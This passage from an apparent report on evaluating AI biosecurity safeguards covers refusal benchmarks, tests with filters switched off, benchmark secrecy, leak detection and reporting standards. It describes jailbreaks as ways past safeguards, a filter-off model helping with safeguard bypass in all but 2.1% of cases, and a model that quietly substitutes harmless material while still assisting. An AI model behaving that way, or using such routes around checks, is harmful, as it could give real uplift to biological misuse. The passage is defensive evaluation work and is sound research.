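Anecdotes about refusals go out of date in the same way. Opus 5.5 refused the question about clinical samples on bede.im in September, more than a month before Anthropic's filter became more lenient, so it might answer the same question now. Scores from before a launch can also go out of date. In SecureBio's pre-release test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, but OpenAI could have made changes since then that affect either figure.

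Even a specific model name can cover several versions. LatchBio says the Grok 4.6 it tested for its September report did significantly better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. Names can also get mixed up. In its summary of the BioTIER reruns, SecureBio says that GPT-5.5 Pro became more lenient, but according to the paper it was GPT-5.5, which has a separate entry in the paper's rankings.

Test results can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester who sends hundreds of hazardous prompts might well get flagged, and would then measure stricter safeguards than most customers face. Testers should therefore ask the provider how it classifies their account, or spread a test over several accounts with the provider's permission.

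Retesting is fairly cheap once the tasks exist. In the bede.im test, one research task cost $2.15 with Claude Opus 5 and $0.05 with a DeepSeek model. At those prices, running 107 tasks three times would cost about $690 per configuration with Claude Opus 5 and $16 with the DeepSeek model, though tasks with large data files could cost more. A company that relies on an agent could afford to run the full set every month and a small sample every week to detect sudden changes.

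### Testing with the filters off

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of a model with and without the filter that normally screens its requests. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One of the tests measures whether an agent will help someone get past a safeguard against the misuse of biology.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | What it shows | Requests refused |
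|---|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | What ordinary users would get | 100% |
| Filter off, first version | What protection remains if the filter fails | 2.1% |
| Filter off, updated version | The same, after OpenAI's changes | 100% |
| No biological safeguards ("railfree") | What the model is able to do | 0% |

With their filters off, OpenAI's earlier models had refused every request on this test, so the 2.1% was a large change. A tester with access only to the production versions would have seen a perfect score throughout and missed the problem.

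SecureBio gives two reasons why the model's behavior without the filter matters, even if customers get the filter as well. An attacker may find a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and a developer may switch the filter off for trusted customers. In the second case, the model's own refusals could be the main protection against a customer who turns out to be untrustworthy.

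The model was also capable enough that its willingness to help mattered. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same task, close to the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The first version with the filter off sometimes replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and then continued to help. SecureBio's researchers think that this reduces the direct risk but that a user could still apply the advice to harmful material.

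SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI provided updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November, so the test came early enough to change the product. But OpenAI had only a week to respond, and a perfect score on the task that exposed the weakness is limited evidence of how the model handles other hazards. OpenAI may have trained the model to recognise this kind of request without making it more careful in general. A better test would use new tasks, unknown to OpenAI, on related hazards.

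Results from a test with the filters off are easy to mistake for a description of the released product. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April, OpenAI kept its biological filter off throughout, so a refusal rate from that test would understate the released product's safeguards.

### Who should see the tasks?

Retesting requires keeping the original tasks, and their owner has to decide who else may see them. If the tasks are public, other researchers can check the labels and repeat the test. But developers collect training data from the internet, and a model trained on the tasks may do well on them without getting better at judging new requests. Some tasks could also give an attacker ideas. Keeping the tasks secret reduces both risks, but outsiders then have to trust the people who wrote them.

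| Benchmark | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| RefusalBench | All 141 main prompts, the code and the scored results | The 15 plainly harmful control prompts and the responses to them |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Two example tasks and the overall results | The other 105 tasks |
| BioTIER | Scores, methods and a few example prompts | The full set, available on request to AI developers and verified researchers, and a held-out set that SecureBio keeps to itself |

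Because RefusalBench's results are public, readers can find mistakes such as its misreported rank correlation. Nobody outside the team can check BioSecBench-Refusal in the same detail.

RefusalBench's main prompts are also safer to publish, because an attacker would learn very little from their templates, than BioSecBench-Refusal's Red-Team tasks, which are worked examples of how to disguise a dangerous request. The better an expert hides the hazard, the stronger the reason to keep the task secret, and the harder it is for anyone else to check the expert's judgement. This is a drawback of expert-written tasks that a larger budget doesn't remove.

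Weidener and colleagues found a partial solution for their control prompts by publishing a hash of each one, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing a single letter of the prompt changes the string, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the string to the prompt. A researcher who gets permission to see the prompts can therefore confirm that nobody has altered them since publication. Someone who guesses the exact wording could also confirm the guess, which is a weakness when prompts come from templates.

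An independent expert has to read a prompt to confirm that it deserves a refusal, because a hash can't show this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The owners of a restricted benchmark could likewise have outside biologists label a random sample of its tasks, then publish how often the biologists agreed.

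#### Detecting leaks

Giving access on request still carries a risk, because the developers who most need a benchmark could also train models on it. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge this and hold back some prompts to detect such training. If a model does much better on the shared prompts than on the held-out ones, it was probably trained on the shared ones.

The check needs a fairly large held-out set. Suppose a model refuses 95% of BioTIER's 398 shared high-risk prompts and 80% of 100 held-out ones. The 95% margin of error for the difference is about eight points, so this 15-point gap is good evidence of a leak if the two sets are equally difficult, but a five-point gap could easily be chance.

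SecureBio's principles for assessing models include several other precautions. It adds canary strings (unique sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find) to its tests, and it forbids companies from training on any part of them. When it runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't share the answers and reports only overall statistics, so that the developer can't optimise for particular tasks.

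Reporting only an overall score conflicts with the main reason for labelling tasks. A developer who learns only that a model refused 60% of benign prompts can't tell whether the problem is in protein engineering or laboratory safety. A reasonable compromise would be to report a score for each label but not for each task, and to leave out labels with very few tasks, because a score for two or three prompts nearly identifies them.

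Some benchmark owners, such as LatchBio, let developers train on their tasks. Training on them may be a good way to improve a model's judgement, but the developer then needs different tasks to test whether it has improved.

#### What a report can safely disclose

The results can be sensitive even if the tasks stay secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would usually get the research question, the general methods, the names of the models, a harmless example and the main findings. Trusted experts would also get detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats the test represents. Only those responsible for fixing a problem, such as the developer or a government agency, would learn exactly how to exploit a particular model.

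Marshall and colleagues broadly followed this approach when they withheld the name of BioTIER's most neglected theme. Developers can ask for the details, but an attacker learns only that there is a gap among the 17 themes in the highest-risk set.

Secrecy about weaknesses can also protect a company's reputation. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies whose products would look bad, advises against publishing an exploitable weakness until the developer has fixed it. But it also suggests a time limit, for example 12 months, after which more people could be told. Without a limit, a developer could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. SecureBio lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

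### How a developer can use labelled results

Wintermute and colleagues intend their labels to help developers adjust refusals to suit a particular product. They don't give a worked example, so here is an invented one, in which a company sells an AI agent to vaccine laboratories and has access to all 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

The company first tests every configuration it sells, running each task three times and counting the majority result. It records the date, the exact model version, the harness, the account type and which safeguards were on. One configuration refuses 24 of the 61 Routine tasks (39%) and 14 of the 46 Red-Team tasks (30%).

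Next, the company breaks down both sets of results by label. Fifteen of the 24 refused Routine tasks are at BSL-3, and most of those require the agent to design something. These are the tasks its customers care about most. The company asks a virologist to check whether any of them should be refused under its own policy.

The company then checks the records of each run to find out which safeguard caused any refusal. In this example, the filter stopped 21 of the 24 Routine tasks, all before the agent had opened a file. Retraining the model would have almost no effect on those refusals. The company needs to narrow the filter's rule on vaccine research or give the filter access to the files.

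If a filter is made more lenient, the model will probably refuse some of the tasks that the filter used to block. GPT-5.5, for example, declined about one in 15 of the Routine tasks that its filter let through. If the filter had blocked 10% of tasks instead of 40%, and the model had still declined one in 15 of the rest, the model's refusals would have risen from 4% to 6% of all tasks. The share of tasks either blocked or declined would then have fallen from 44% to 16%, not to the 14% expected if the model's refusals had stayed at 4%. The real total might be higher than 16%, because the model is probably more likely to decline the tasks that the filter used to block.

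Before the company makes the filter more lenient, it should also test the model on hazardous requests with the filter off, as SecureBio did. If the model refuses only 2% of them, the filter is providing nearly all the protection, and the model will probably answer each hazardous request that the looser filter newly lets through.

After the change, the company runs both halves of the benchmark again. The configuration now answers twelve Routine tasks that it previously refused and refuses three that it previously answered, so it refuses 15 of the 61 (25%). If the change had made no real difference, tasks would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Weidener and colleagues chose for comparing successive versions of Claude Opus. It accounts for the fact that both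 runs used the same tasks. If the company treated the runs as independent samples instead, the 15-point drop would have a margin of error of 16 points, and the company might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

The Red-Team half gives less certainty. If the new filter still catches all 14 hazards that the old one caught, the true share of such hazards that it would miss could be as high as 22%, by the Wilson formula. To rule out a loss of more than 5%, a company would need about 73 hazards that the old filter caught, and the new one would have to catch them all. BioSecBench-Refusal has 46 Red-Team tasks in total, so it can detect only a large loss of protection.

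The company also has to avoid fitting the filter to these particular tasks. It could use half of them to diagnose the problem and keep the other half for the final check, but each half would be even smaller. It would be better to have an expert write new tasks under the label that caused the trouble, in this case perhaps 30 more BSL-3 design tasks, some legitimate and some hazardous. That would cost far less than a whole new benchmark.

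OpenAI checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on its new models. Developers could keep a similar list of legitimate requests that their models once wrongly refused, and test each new model on it before release. The question about clinical samples would be a good one to include.

A company that can't change the filter can still use the breakdown to choose a different configuration, or apply for a trusted-access programme. A report that a filter blocks most BSL-3 vaccine design is also more useful to the provider than a complaint that the product refuses too much.

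Tracking only one number from test to test can mislead developers. LatchBio combines the refusal rate on Red-Team tasks and the completion rate on Routine tasks in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if either rate is low. xAI reports an average score of 62.1% for Grok 4.6 across different harnesses. A system that refused everything would rightly score zero, but one that refused half of all tasks at random would score 50%. The harmonic mean also gives the two rates equal weight. That suits xAI, which says it considers wrongful refusals as serious a risk as helping with misuse, but other developers may weigh the two differently.

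### Shared rules for reporting

Outsiders can compare companies' results only if the companies report the same things. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, makes seven recommendations to developers:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with the rate of wrongful refusals on benign prompts.
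2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
3. Assess each major configuration separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.
4. Specify how safeguards will become stronger as models offer more uplift.
5. Explain how new findings lead to a reassessment of the safeguards.
6. Give vetted researchers access to more capable scientific models through special programmes.
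7. Add other forms of oversight wherever those programmes relax the model's restrictions.

The first recommendation depends on labels, so it will be hard to follow until the labels mean the same thing across benchmarks. A shared benchmark would need either agreed labels for disputed cases, such as research on antidotes, or separate results for them.

GovAI also points out that current tests mostly cover safeguards in the model and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A developer whose model answers more questions might be safer than its refusal rate suggests if it closely monitors how verified customers use the answers. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" that would take all these safeguards into account. They would be more complete than a refusal rate, but much harder for an outsider to verify.

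The older STREAM standard is a checklist for reports on what models can do in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should report the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results, and how well automatic graders agree with people or with other graders. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company could make a model look less dangerous by reporting only results with the safeguards on. SecureBio's tests with the filters off are meant to provide the missing results.

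STREAM would need some additions to suit refusal tests. Its summary checklist has no items for the date of the test, the type of account, or the share of refusals that came from each safeguard. The date matters little for a fixed model, but it matters a great deal for a filter that can change within a week. STREAM also grades only how clearly a developer reports a test, so a poor benchmark with excellent documentation could get full marks.

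In 2026, Concordia AI and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched a working group on tests of biological capability. Its members will come from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They plan to agree on shared terms and the minimum details every report should include. NTI warns that without consistent reporting, people may blame or credit a model for differences that come from the configuration or the design of the test.

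Chinese participation is important because several of the most permissive models in BioTIER come from Chinese developers, and users can download many of these models. A downloaded model has no separate filter unless the user adds one. Evaluators should therefore report the model's own refusals, and state when they are comparing it with a filtered product.

The same few organisations are behind much of this work. SecureBio built BioTIER, tests models for OpenAI and gives the NTI group technical advice. Two of its researchers are among STREAM's eight authors. Luca Righetti of GovAI worked on both STREAM and the seven recommendations. Some overlap is unavoidable because few people have the necessary expertise, but a standard written by this group could miss the same things as the group's own benchmarks. The NTI group's reporting rules will be voluntary, and a developer with poor results would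 have little reason to follow them unless customers or governments insisted.
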